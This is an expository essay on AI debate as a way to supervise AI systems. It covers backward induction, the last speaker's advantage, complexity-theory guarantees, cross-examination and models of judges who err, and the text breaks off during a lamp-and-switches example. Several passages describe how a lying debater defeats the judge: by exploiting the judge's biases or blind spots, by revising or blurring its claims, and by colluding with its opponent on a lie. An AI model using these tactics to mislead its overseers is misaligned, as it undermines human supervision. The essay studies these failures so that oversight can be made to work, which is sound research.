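# Backward induction in AI debate: does the last word decide the outcome, and what happens when debaters cannot search the whole game?

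## How a debate is solved from its last statement

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that humans cannot answer or check on their own. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over a question in front of a judge who knows less or reasons less well than they do, and the debater the judge prefers earns the reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

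Their starting point was the limit of human feedback. People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced. For hard enough questions even that fails, because the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for them to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but the supposed flaw may be bogus, and then somebody has to point that out too. Debate turns this regress into a game. The simplest version has five steps:

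1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to some limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is exactly the other's loss, so each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

The judge also needs an instruction, and Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Debaters choose their own answers, so each can pick the one it expects to defend best. Because the arguments serve to shape these answers during training, the trained system can give its answer at step 2 and stop.

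The central claim of Irving and colleagues is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, debaters that train by self-play, against copies of themselves, should move towards honest answers because honest answers win. The analogy is with the board game Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a master's move is good but can watch two masters play to the end and count the score.

### A debate about a holiday

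Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, says Alaska. Bob says Bali. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The judge can follow each statement but had not thought of the passport or the expedited service until a debater brought it up.

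Now let the rules cut the debate off after two, three or four statements.

| Statements heard | Last speaker | Last statement | The judge's view | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Bob | Bali | Bali sounds warmer than Alaska | Bob |
| 3 | Alice | The passport won't arrive in time | Bali is impossible | Alice |
| 4 | Bob | Expedited service takes two weeks | Bali is possible after all | Bob |

Each added statement makes whoever spoke last the winner, even though the facts about Bali and Alaska stay the same. If debates generally went this way, the verdict would depend only on the length limit, and rewarding debaters for such verdicts would teach them nothing about the truth. Irving and colleagues accept this, writing that "the model is not working" if statements are still swinging the judge to the other side at the end of a debate. They add that anyone can measure the problem by asking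 the judge for an opinion after each statement.

The outcome stops flipping when a debater makes a statement to which no convincing reply exists. In the holiday example, the debate runs until one debater no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns. If Alice has no reply to the expedited service, a limit of five or fifty statements gives the same result as a limit of four. If she does have a reply, such as a six-week backlog at the passport office, Bob needs an answer to it. A reply is "convincing" if it convinces this particular judge, so a false statement could be as unanswerable as a true one if the judge has the wrong blind spot. The hope is that a lying debater will usually run out of convincing replies before an honest one does.

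### Working backwards

A game tree shows every debate the rules permit. It starts from the opening position, and each branch is a statement a debater could make, leading to a new position. Each leaf is a finished debate, where the judge gives a verdict. The four statements about Bali form one path through the tree. Other paths include statements about the beaches, the weather in February, Hawaii, or anything else either debater might have brought up.

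Backward induction solves such a game from the leaves. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (Apt and Simon, 2022) presents it as a short algorithm. The algorithm picks a position whose continuations are all leaves, finds the continuation that is best for the player to move, and labels the position with that continuation's result. It then erases the continuations, which makes the position a leaf, and repeats these steps until only the opening position remains. The label on the opening position is the value of the game, meaning the result when both sides play their best. The choices made along the way form a full strategy for each player.

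When one side must win and the other must lose, the procedure labels every position "Alice" or "Bob". A position gets the label of the player whose turn it is if at least one possible next position already has that label, and otherwise it gets the opponent's label. Every position, including the first, gets exactly one label, so exactly one player has a winning strategy in any finite game of this kind, as Apt and Simon prove.

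In the holiday debate with a limit of four statements, a win for Alice scores +1 and a win for Bob scores −1. After Alice's passport objection, Bob has one statement left. Praising the beaches would lose him the debate (+1), since the traveller still couldn't get there. Mentioning the expedited service would win it (−1), so he does that, and the passport objection is therefore worth −1. Alice could instead have said "Wait, no... Hawaii!", but under the rules switching answers concedes the debate, so that is also worth −1. If her other replies are no better, she loses from the position after "Alaska, Bali", and she should not have opened with Alaska.

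This is how the case for honesty is supposed to work. Bob's fourth statement need never occur, because Alice foresees it and changes her first statement. This foresight also lets a short debate stand in for a tree that no human could read, because the path that two strong debaters take is evidence about the lines they avoided. Irving and colleagues proved an idealised version of this, in which best play lets a judge with modest computing power settle any problem in the very large class PSPACE.

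### Two different last-word advantages

Suppose Alice foresees all this and opens with Bali, which really is the best choice. The limit is still four statements, so Bob speaks second and fourth. If the passport is the only objection anyone could raise, Alice wins even though Bob speaks last. She uses the third statement to mention the expedited service, whether or not Bob has raised the passport yet, and this leaves him with no unanswered objection for his final statement.

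Give Bob a second objection, for instance that the rainy season has begun, and let it too have a perfectly good answer. Now Alice is in trouble. Bob spends his second statement on something harmless. Alice can deal with only one objection in the third, and Bob raises the other in the fourth. Write *x* for the objection she answers and *y* for the one he raises, and let φ(*x*, *y*) be +1 if they match and −1 if they don't. Alice has to choose first, and the best she can get is −1. If she could choose after Bob, she would always get +1. The general fact is an inequality that holds for any φ:

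max<sub>x</sub> min<sub>y</sub> φ(x, y) ≤ min<sub>y</sub> max<sub>x</sub> φ(x, y)

The left side of the inequality is what Alice can secure when she moves before Bob, and the right side is what she can secure when she moves after him. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, apply the inequality to a mathematical model of debate and conclude that the second debater "always has an edge", although the edge can be zero. The last-mover advantage is this gain from making the final statement when both sides play as well as possible.

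Recency bias is a different effect, in which a judge gives extra weight to whatever came last, regardless of merit. The judge who turned down Bali need not have had this bias, because the last statement raised an objection that went unanswered and the judge took it seriously.

An early experiment by Irving and colleagues shows that moving last can help a debater even when the judge does not favour the latest statement. Two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, which served as judge. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and both chose their moves by an extensive search of the game. The classifier received all six pixels at once with no record of their order, so it could not have favoured the latest. The honest program still won more often when it moved second (90.4% of images) than when it moved first (87.4%). When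 the dishonest program did not have to name its false digit in advance, the honest program won on 81.5% of images moving second and 67.4% moving first.

When judges read the arguments in sequence, position bias is hard to separate from a last-mover advantage. *Debatrix* (2024), which presents a system for judging human debates with language models, reports that in competition debates between four teams, GPT-4 always picked one of the two teams that spoke in the second half, and usually the very last. The paper classes this as position bias, but its suggested explanation is that the last speaker can refute the others without being refuted, which is a last-mover advantage, or at least a judge's reaction to one. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) likewise reports that taking turns favours the second debater, which either effect could explain.

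A judge may instead favour whatever information came first, a tendency known as anchoring. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, they rewrote one side's speeches to exploit anchoring or another weakness, such as a preference for long answers or respect for jargon. Taken together, the rewrites moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The estimate for anchoring alone was 9.2 points, but it was too uncertain to establish an effect.

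Recency bias and last-mover advantage need different fixes. Better instructions or a better judge might remove a recency bias, but a last-mover advantage would persist even with a flawless judge, so removing it means changing the rules. Irving and colleagues list possible changes, including simultaneous statements, a pair of debates with the order reversed, and a points handicap like the one that compensates the second player in Go.

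### Why the zero-sum reward matters

Backward induction has a poor reputation in some parts of game theory, mostly because of the centipede game. Two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or continue, and the total payoff tends to grow as they go on. In the six-step version that Apt and Simon use, the payoffs for stopping at each step are (1, 0), (0, 2), (3, 1), (2, 4), (5, 3) and (4, 6), with the first player's payoff listed first. If neither player stops, they get (6, 5).

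At the last step, the second player prefers 6 to 5 and stops. The first player foresees this and stops one step earlier, taking 5 instead of 4. The same reasoning applies at every earlier step, so the first player stops immediately and the players get 1 and 0.

Most people find this hard to accept, and with good reason, because stopping at once is right only if the other player would otherwise stop soon. The economist Robert Aumann proved that, in games without relevant ties, players follow backward induction if their rationality is common knowledge. This means that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker replied that Aumann's definition of rationality involves reasoning about positions that the player knows will never arise. Using a different definition, he built a model in which rationality is common knowledge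 and play still departs from backward induction.

Experiments with chess players in the centipede game have produced very different results. In *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) found that 69% of them stopped immediately, including every grandmaster. In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) ran a close copy of the experiment, and 3.9% of first movers stopped immediately, including none of the sixteen grandmasters who moved first. First movers who continued in this second experiment earned $44.85 on average, compared with a certain $4 for stopping, so the best move depends on the opponent.

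An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's equilibrium strategy guarantees that player at least their equilibrium payoff against any opponent, even an irrational one. If Bob had a reply that pushed Alice below her equilibrium payoff, it would raise his own by the same amount, so he would gain by switching and the pair would not be an equilibrium. A debater with a winning strategy therefore doesn't need to predict how its opponent will play. The reward has to stay zero-sum for this to hold, and Irving and colleagues advise against giving both debaters extra reward for seeming honest, since the two could then agree on a lie.

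The guarantee requires a player who can compute the strategy. Levitt and colleagues gave the same chess players a zero-sum game called Race to 100, in which players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins. Working backward shows that a player who reaches 90 can force a win, as can one who reaches 80, and so on down to 10, which the second player can always reach. In 57.3% of games, a player reached 10 and then hit every winning total after it. In a second version, players could add up to 10. The winning totals became 89, 78, 67 and so on down to 1, so the first player could win by starting with 1. This happened in only 12.6% of games, and in nearly two-thirds neither player got onto the winning totals before 78.

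### Equilibria for debaters that learn

Debates in ordinary language have far larger game trees than Race to 100, and the debaters are trained networks with limited capacity. A network that can't work out everything a position implies is in practice like a player who can't see the whole board, which is partly why Irving and colleagues speak of equilibria rather than best play. Training also may not find the equilibrium. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the post that announced the proposal, says that self-play has worked well for Go but comes with "no theoretical guarantees".

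Two further terms describe how strong a result about debate is. A dominant strategy is best whatever the opponent does, so if honesty is dominant, a debater can learn it once and keep it. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy first and the other then makes the best possible reply. A Stackelberg result means that for every dishonest strategy Alice might adopt, Bob has a reply that beats it, but he may need a different reply each time. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, call this "a technically much weaker condition" and say that training for dominant strategies is much more stable in practice.

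Suppose the debaters have unlimited computing power and the verdict is win-or-lose. If Bob can beat each of Alice's strategies, then Alice has no winning strategy, so by the labelling argument Bob has a single strategy that beats them all. Finding or carrying out that strategy may take far more computation than replying to one particular lie. With limited computation, Bob may therefore be able to answer any given dishonest opponent but have no general method for answering all of them.

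If the debaters can search every line of argument, which rules and judges make backward induction favour the true answer, and when does the last speaker win regardless of the truth? How much of the guarantee remains if they can't search every line, as will be true of every model trained to debate in practice?

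## Proofs for debaters who can search every line of argument

To prove their theorem, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program, H, that must finish in polynomial time. Its running time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Trying every combination of *n* yes-or-no choices takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps, which is too many for H. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

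If H works alone, the questions it can answer form the class P. If Alice can make one statement, *x*, before H decides, the answer to a question *q* is "yes" when some *x* makes H accept, written ∃x H(q, x). Questions of this kind form the class NP. For example, H might take too long to find a factor of a large number, but if Alice names one, H only has to do the division.

Bob then replies with a statement *y*. Alice wins only if her statement holds up against every possible reply, so the formula becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where ∀ means "for all". For example, a judge who can only compare two holiday destinations can find the best of thousands this way, because Bob will name a better one than Alice's if there is one. Each further statement adds another ∃ or ∀ and takes the debate one level up the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes, each containing the one before. Irving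 and colleagues pair the levels with ways of training an AI system.

| Statements | Formula | Class | Comparable training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | Supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ<sub>2</sub>P | Two-round games |
| *n* (fixed) | ∃x<sub>0</sub> ∀x<sub>1</sub> … H(q, x<sub>0</sub>, x<sub>1</sub>, …) | Σ<sub>n</sub>P | *n*-round games |
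| Polynomial in the length of *q* | The same, with more statements for longer questions | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

PSPACE contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of turns and running a deterministic simulation for exponentially many steps. Most complexity theorists expect PSPACE to be much larger than P, but nobody has proved that they differ. Even P versus NP was still open in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026).

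The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a polynomial-length debate gives the right answer.

### Reading the formula from the inside out

Take a tiny debate in which every statement is a single bit. Alice chooses *x*, Bob chooses *y*, and Alice chooses *z*. H accepts if at least one of *x* and *y* is 1 and *z* differs from *y*. Alice wants H to accept, so the formula is ∃x ∀y ∃z H(x, y, z), and the way to evaluate it is to start at the right:

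- At *z*, Alice can always pick the opposite of *y*. She therefore wins from every position except *x* = 0, *y* = 0, where neither choice helps her.
- At *y*, Bob wins by choosing 0 if *x* is 0. If *x* is 1, both his choices lose.
- At *x*, Alice picks 1, and the formula is true.

This is backward induction, with ∃ marking Alice's turns and ∀ marking Bob's.

If we swap the last two moves, Bob chooses *y* after seeing *z*. He copies Alice's bit and H rejects. Changing only the speaking order makes the other side win, so the last word can matter. The theorem means only that for each problem someone could design a judge whose verdict matches the truth under best play in a given speaking order. Nobody can design a human judge for each problem. Irving and colleagues infer that above some threshold of judging ability, the debaters' own capacity is the main limit, and they leave it to experiments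 to find out whether people are above that threshold.

To complete the proof, Irving and colleagues cite a textbook result that every PSPACE problem has a formula of this kind. Li and colleagues trace the underlying idea to 1981 work by Chandra and colleagues. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) sketch the reason in *Debate is efficient with your time*. A machine with *m* bits of memory has at most about 2<sup>m</sup> possible states. Suppose Alice claims that it gets from its starting state to "accept" in 2<sup>m</sup> steps. She names the state it is in halfway through, and Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong. After *m* rounds, they disagree about a single step, which H can check. In the formula, the ∃ is Alice's choice of a midpoint and the ∀ is Bob's choice of a half. The argument does not depend on how H works, so it still holds if H consults a person.

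### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues apply the same halving to counting prime numbers. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) uses a small case of this to demonstrate its debate rules. There are 8 primes up to 20 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19). Alice claims there are 9. The judge can add and check whether a single number is prime.

| Interval in dispute | Alice's claim | True count | How Alice splits her claim | True split | Half Bob picks |
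|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 9 | 8 | 5 in 1–10, 4 in 11–20 | 4 and 4 | 1–10 |
| 1–10 | 5 | 4 | 3 in 1–5, 2 in 6–10 | 3 and 1 | 6–10 |
| 6–10 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 6–8, 1 in 9–10 | 1 and 0 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 0 | 9 is prime, 10 is not | Neither is prime | 9 |

The judge checks 9, finds that it is 3 × 3, and Alice loses.

She could not have avoided this by splitting her claim differently. Her two numbers have to add up to 9, or the judge immediately rejects them. The true numbers add up to 8, so at least one of hers must be wrong. She can put the error in the second half by saying 4 and 5, or make both halves wrong by saying 6 and 3. Bob then picks a half with a wrong total, and she has to defend that total for a smaller interval. The same arithmetic applies in every row until only one number is left.

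Backward induction gives the same result, starting from the last move. A false claim about a single number loses because the judge checks it. A false claim about two numbers also loses, because any way of splitting it leaves a false claim about at least one of them. The same reasoning extends to claims about all 20 numbers. If a claim is true, Alice can split it into true claims, which leaves Bob nothing false to pick. Alice's only winning first statement is therefore 8.

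Bob makes the last move in this debate, but moving last gives no advantage. A closing speech after his last move wouldn't help Alice, because the verdict depends only on whether 9 is prime. If Alice instead opens with 8 and Bob is the one lying, he still moves last, but whichever halves he picks, he ends up at a number that Alice has described correctly, and he loses.

The method matters more for large numbers. Counting the primes up to 2<sup>100</sup> takes about a hundred halvings, while the fastest algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2<sup>50</sup> steps, or about a quadrillion.

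Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a judge can decide a debate by reading very little of it. In their protocol, Alice writes out the computation that decides the question as a logic circuit, giving the output of every gate. Bob then either accepts the computation or points to one gate. The judge reads that gate's number, its output and its two inputs, which come to about 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates. The researchers prove that for a close variant of PSPACE, the number of bits the judge needs grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Bob again has the last word, but he wins only if the gate he points to is wrong or Alice's final output supports his side.

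### What the proof needs

The proofs hold only if the judge is right about the final claim and the debate has enough rounds to reach a claim that the judge can check. Debaters also have to stick to what they have said and have enough computing power to find the best move. The prime debate shows what goes wrong when each condition is missing.

Suppose the judge thinks 9 is prime. Alice's false claim now wins, because she can choose splits that keep the error in whatever interval contains 9. A judge who thinks 7 isn't prime causes the same problem, since Bob can defeat the correct total of 8 by steering towards 7. A judge who is right about 95% of the twenty numbers could still get every debate wrong if a debater knows where the one mistake is. The judge also has to accept that one refuted claim loses the debate, which Irving and colleagues worry people will find unnatural. If Bob makes a moving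 point and a weaker one, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one.

A debate with too few rounds ends before the dispute is resolved. After two halvings, Alice says there are 2 primes between 6 and 10 and Bob says there is 1. Barnes and colleagues stop at about this point because their judge can check five numbers. A judge who can check only one number at a time would have to guess, and might well side with whoever spoke last.

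If Alice can revise her claims, she can always escape. She splits 9 into 5 and 4, Bob picks the first half, and she explains that she really meant 4 and 5. In the formula, this moves her choice to after Bob's, which gives her a last-mover advantage. In the digit experiment by Irving and colleagues, the honest program, moving first with four pixels, won on 83.8% of images when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, but only 51.0% when it didn't. The difference was smaller with six pixels. Similarly, when Barnes and colleagues had people debate physics puzzles, dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and changed the subject. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably reach the right answer.

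For some questions, a liar's answer has no false half for the opponent to pick. If a simulation involves chance at each step, a lying Alice can choose the random events so that every step looks plausible while the outcome as a whole is extremely improbable. The theorem holds again if the random numbers are fixed as part of the question, but Irving and colleagues think realistic debaters probably couldn't learn the resulting game. They leave open how to debate such questions.

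In the prime debate, Bob relies most on the assumption of unlimited computation. He has to know the true count to pick the false half, and finding it for numbers up to 2<sup>100</sup> takes a lot of computation. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the guarantee shrinks from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems where a judge with access to random numbers can check a single written proof.

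In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger (2020) explains that the theorem gives a human judge who knows the debaters are playing optimally reason to trust their answer to any PSPACE question. The judge might still be unable to verify that answer. If we don't assume optimal play and count only answers the judge can verify, debate reaches NP.

A commenter on Hubinger's post argued that if nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, then nobody can build the optimal debaters either, so an argument that optimal debaters are safe doesn't cover any real system. Another commenter replied that it is still useful to know what happens at the optimum, just as people trust a learning algorithm more if it provably converges under ideal conditions. This is a fair reason to prefer debate to a method with no such proof, but it doesn't show that nearly optimal debaters are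 nearly honest. Irving and colleagues hope that they are, but call this hope "far from a solid argument".

### Questions too deep for the debate

When a debate has too few rounds to settle a question, the best answer may be that it can't be settled in that many rounds. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater for admitting ignorance, but only if the debater can show that the ignorance is justified. Otherwise, a debater could win on any question by claiming that the answer is impossible to know.

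Their example is a game that ends in a number. One player wants a high number and the other wants a low one, and they disagree about whether best play gives 4 or less. The debate allows two moves, although some paths through the game take three.

In one version of the game, the low player can reach a 4 or a 2 within two moves whatever the high player does. Longer paths don't affect the answer, so claiming that the answer is unknown fails. In the other version, best play takes three moves and gives 5. The high player follows that path, and the low player can leave it only by taking a 10, which is even worse for the claim of "4 or less". After the two allowed moves, the debate has reached an unresolved position, so the high player has shown that the answer depends on something deeper than the debate can go.

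The same approach works for a long board game and a debate of 100 moves. Alice says that the game will take too long to decide. The two then play it out, with Bob trying to win within 100 moves and Alice trying to stop him. If Bob succeeds, he has refuted her claim; otherwise it stands. In the prime debate, if only two halvings were allowed and the judge could check only single numbers, ignorance about the total up to 20 would be justified.

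This gives the judge a third option besides guessing or siding with the last speaker, but it only works if the judge sets the right standard of proof. Irving and colleagues note that it would be obvious if debaters pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless. It would be much harder to notice that a debater should have pleaded ignorance and didn't, if the opponent couldn't win by pointing this out.

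### Questioning copies of a debater

Plain debate can't solve problems outside PSPACE, however strong the debaters are. Barnes and colleagues explain that a computer can solve any debate of this kind by backtracking through the possible transcripts one at a time, which takes only about as much memory as one transcript. In practice, the limit matters when an argument depends on something too big to describe to the judge, because the debater has to describe it vaguely and can decide later what the description meant.

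In their version of the prime debate, the liar says there are 2 primes "between 5 and 10". If 5 counts, this is true (5 and 7), but then the liar has counted 5 twice, once in each half. If 5 doesn't count, the halves don't overlap, but the claim is false. A liar who can wait to see which part Bob attacks will choose whichever meaning makes that part correct.

Cross-examination removes this option. Bob questions a copy of Alice saved at the moment she made the statement, so the copy doesn't know which part he will attack. He asks it to define the interval using "<", ">" and "=", and it replies that "between" means greater than 5 and at most 10. He can quote this answer to the judge and attack the count. If the copy had included 5, he would have attacked how the halves fit together.

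A single clarifying question could have dealt with this case. The harder case is a computation that runs for 2<sup>n</sup> steps and whose states are too large for the judge to read. Alice gives vague descriptions of the state at the start, middle and end of a stretch of the computation. Exponentially many readings of the middle description may fit the first half, and exponentially many may fit the second, with none that fits both. Bob then can't find the false half with any reasonable number of ordinary questions.

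Bob can do this with copies of Alice from the start of the debate, because he can ask them for any bit of any state. The debaters are identical, so he also knows how these copies tend to answer. If they answer consistently, their answers amount to a complete record of the computation, which would be too long to write down. Bob can halve this record as he halved the primes. When the dispute reaches a single step, Alice might try to change a bit to make that step look right. Bob then asks the early copies about that bit, several times if necessary, and shows the judge the contradiction.

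This takes debate up to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Alice's copies in effect commit her to the whole proof, and the judge looks at only a few bits of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use "cross-examination", but for their protocol in which Bob points to a faulty gate. That protocol involves no copies and stays within their variant of PSPACE.

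The NEXP result still requires debaters with unlimited computation, and Barnes and colleagues suspect that the game with copies has no equilibrium. A lying debater wants its answers to agree with those of its own copies but to be unpredictable to its opponent, who is also a copy. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players think alike and teammates lose if their moves don't match. If a team settles on rock, the other team can predict it and play paper. If the teammates choose at random instead, their moves often won't match.

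## Models of a judge who errs or hears only part of the evidence

In the prime debate, a judge's mistaken belief about one number could make the honest debater lose every debate. Real judges hold many mistaken beliefs and run out of time before hearing everything relevant. We can use a few small mathematical models to calculate how much these limitations affect the outcome and how much they help whoever speaks last.

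### Mistakes scattered at random

The first model is only an illustration. It uses an idealised game tree that the computer scientist Judea Pearl studied around 1980 to learn how much of a tree a game-playing program has to search. In *The Solution for the Branching Factor of the Alpha-Beta Pruning Algorithm*, Pearl assumes that every position offers the same number of moves, all games have the same length, and each leaf has a random value unrelated to the others.

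In the debate version, a liar and an honest debater take turns, and the liar speaks last. Each has *b* possible statements at every turn. The judge should favour the honest debater at every leaf, but at each leaf mistakenly favours the liar with probability *e*. Both debaters know where all the mistakes are and play perfectly.

Backward induction starts with the liar's closing statement. The liar is stuck only if the judge gets all *b* possible endings right, which has probability (1 − e)<sup>b</sup>. The liar's chance of winning from such a position is therefore 1 − (1 − e)<sup>b</sup>. Anyone who moves earlier loses only if all *b* statements leave the opponent winning:

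mover's chance = 1 − (next mover's chance)<sup>b</sup>

Suppose the judge errs at 5% of leaves, each speaker has 20 possible statements, and the liar opens and closes a three-statement debate.

- Before the closing statement, the liar's chance is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64.2%.
- Before the middle statement, the honest debater's chance is 1 − 0.642<sup>20</sup>, or 99.986%.
- Before the opening statement, the liar's chance is 1 − 0.99986<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.3%.

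The liar would win from most closing positions, but the honest debater has 20 ways to steer towards one of the others. With 100 possible statements, the honest debater can rarely do this, because the liar can win from almost every closing position.

| Liar's chance of winning | b = 20 | b = 50 | b = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the liar's closing statement | 64.2% | 92.3% | 99.4% |
| Before the honest debater's statement | 0.014% | 1.8% | 55.2% |
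| Before the liar's opening statement | 0.28% | 60.2% | Almost 100% |

Longer debates can be modeled as a series of exchanges, each made up of an honest statement and the liar's reply. Adding an exchange changes the liar's chance of winning from *e* to [1 − (1 − e)<sup>b</sup>]<sup>b</sup>. A 5% chance falls to 0.014% with *b* = 20 but rises to 55% with *b* = 100, and more exchanges move it further in the same direction. The break-even error rate *e\**, which an exchange leaves unchanged, satisfies (1 − e\*)<sup>b</sup> = e\*. Writing *x* for 1 − e\* gives x = 1 − x<sup>b</sup>, an equation that also appears in Pearl's analysis.

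The break-even rate is 38% for *b* = 2, 10.6% for *b* = 20, 3.3% for *b* = 100 and about 0.5% for *b* = 1,000. Nau (1979), in *Quality of Decision Versus Depth of Search on Game Trees*, proved that each *b* has exactly one such rate, and that as the game gets longer, the last player's chance of having a forced win goes to 1 above that rate and to 0 below it. Near the break-even rate, the result depends heavily on the length of the debate. With *b* = 50 the break-even rate is 5.6%, so a 5% error rate is just low enough for the honest debater to win if the debate is long enough. The liar still wins 60% of three-statement debates, but almost no five-statement ones.

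The same theorem covers debates in which the honest debater speaks last. The last speaker then wins each leaf with probability 1 − *e*, so the honest debater wins long debates unless *e* is above 1 − *e\**. For *b* = 20, the honest debater would still win if the judge were wrong at 89% of leaves. Whoever speaks last wins long debates when the error rate is between *e\** and 1 − *e\**. This range is 38% to 62% when there are two possible statements, and 3.3% to 96.7% when there are a hundred.

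Nau also did the calculation for a judge who in effect tosses a coin at every leaf of the game tree. If debaters choose between two statements at each turn, the last speaker has a forced win in 88% of five-statement debates and 99% of nine-statement ones. If they choose among eight, the last speaker is practically certain to have a forced win in a three-statement debate.

People can say far more than a hundred things at any point in a conversation, so if this model were realistic, debate would be close to hopeless whenever the liar spoke last. But the model assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent, which is doubtful.

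### Mistakes with a common cause

Suppose instead that all the judge's mistakes come from one misconception. The judge has a 5% chance of holding it, and if so, favours the liar at every leaf. The liar then wins 5% of debates, however many statements are available and however long the debate lasts. This is far less often than at *b* = 100, where the liar almost always wins, but more often than at *b* = 20, where the liar wins 0.3% of debates, because the honest debater can no longer steer the debate to a leaf that the judge gets right.

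Where a judge's mistakes fall can matter more than how many there are. Suppose one of the liar's 100 possible closing statements always fools the judge, whatever was said before. This judge is wrong at only 1% of leaves, well below the 3.3% threshold, but the liar always wins by closing with that statement. Suppose instead that the judge is right at every leaf that follows one of the honest debater's 100 possible opening statements, and wrong at every other leaf. The honest debater always wins by choosing that opening, even though the judge is wrong at 99% of leaves.

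A bias that a debater can exploit anywhere is therefore much more dangerous than one would expect from its share of all errors. Respect for jargon, one of the weaknesses that Liu and colleagues tested, might be such a bias, since a debater can use jargon on almost any topic.

Devroye and Kamoun (1996), in *Random Minimax Game Trees*, put a random number on every branch of a tree and gave each leaf the sum of the numbers on its path, so leaves that share most of a path have similar values. When each number is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0, the average number per move under best play changes continuously with *p* in very long games, whereas in the tree with independent wins and losses, the result jumps from one player to the other at the threshold.

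### When looking further ahead makes play worse

The debaters in these examples search to the end of the debate. Nau was mainly interested in programs that can't search that far. Such a program looks a fixed number of moves ahead, estimates how good each resulting position is, and works backward as if its estimates were exact. Programmers assumed that looking further ahead would lead to better moves.

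*Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) proves that there are infinitely many game trees for which searching deeper leads to worse decisions, unless the search reaches the end of the game. In the simplest of these trees, every position where the choice matters has one right move and one wrong one. With one quite accurate estimator, a program that looked one move ahead chose correctly 99.6% of the time. Looking eleven moves ahead reduced this to 71%, and looking seventeen ahead made it no better than chance. Nau explains that a deeper search makes it more likely that all the options get the same estimate, so the program has to pick among them at random.

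Part of the cause is the same last-player effect. A program tends to find forced wins everywhere if its search stops after its own move, and forced losses if it stops after the opponent's. A debater with this problem could misjudge its position because of where its search stopped.

Chess programs don't behave this way, and Nau (1982) tried to explain why in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*. Nau compared two games with the same moves. Players take turns cutting a board of 0s and 1s in half and throwing one half away, until a single square decides the winner. In the first game, devised by Pearl, the values of the squares are independent. In the second, they come from random steps along the branches of the game tree, so nearby positions tend to be about equally strong. In both games, the program estimates the strength of a position by counting the 1s.

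| Chance of a correct choice with 14 moves left | Independent squares | Related squares |
|---|---|---|
| Looking 1 move ahead | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| Looking 12 moves ahead | 50.1% | 98.1% |

In the first game, the estimates became much more accurate towards the end of the board, but deeper search still made the choices worse. Nau concluded that gradual change in the strength of a position is probably one reason deeper search does not have this effect in chess.

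Two debates that differ only in their latest statement share most of their transcript, so debate may well resemble the game with related squares. If so, a debater that looks further ahead should usually argue better. The exceptions would be debates in which one statement can overturn everything before it, as the passport objection did to the case for Bali. The number of possible statements at each turn is also a concern, because Nau later proved that estimators with certain properties make deeper search harmful on any tree with enough moves at each position.

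### Debates about single facts

A judge can also go wrong without making any mistake, by hearing too little. Kovařík and Carey represent this with what they call a feature debate. A world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, like the pixels of an image. The question asks for a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of these features. The debate then goes as follows:

1. Both debaters see the whole world, and each privately chooses an answer, a<sub>1</sub> or a<sub>2</sub>.
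2. They take turns revealing one feature at a time, *N* each, with a random choice of who starts.
3. The judge knows how likely each possible world was beforehand, updates correctly on the revealed features, and arrives at an expected value *f̂* for the true answer.
4. The first debater's reward is |f̂ − a<sub>2</sub>| − |f̂ − a<sub>1</sub>|, and the second debater's is the negative of this. The answer closer to *f̂* wins.

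The debate error is the distance between the winning answer and the truth. Debaters never lie about a feature, since the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it. They can still mislead by choosing which features to reveal, because this judge doesn't consider their reasons for choosing them.

In a small case of one of their examples, three switches control a lamp, which is on when an odd number of switches are on. The judge thinks each switch has a 1% chance of being on. In fact all three are on, so the lamp is too. Each debater can make one statement, about a switch or about something irrelevant.

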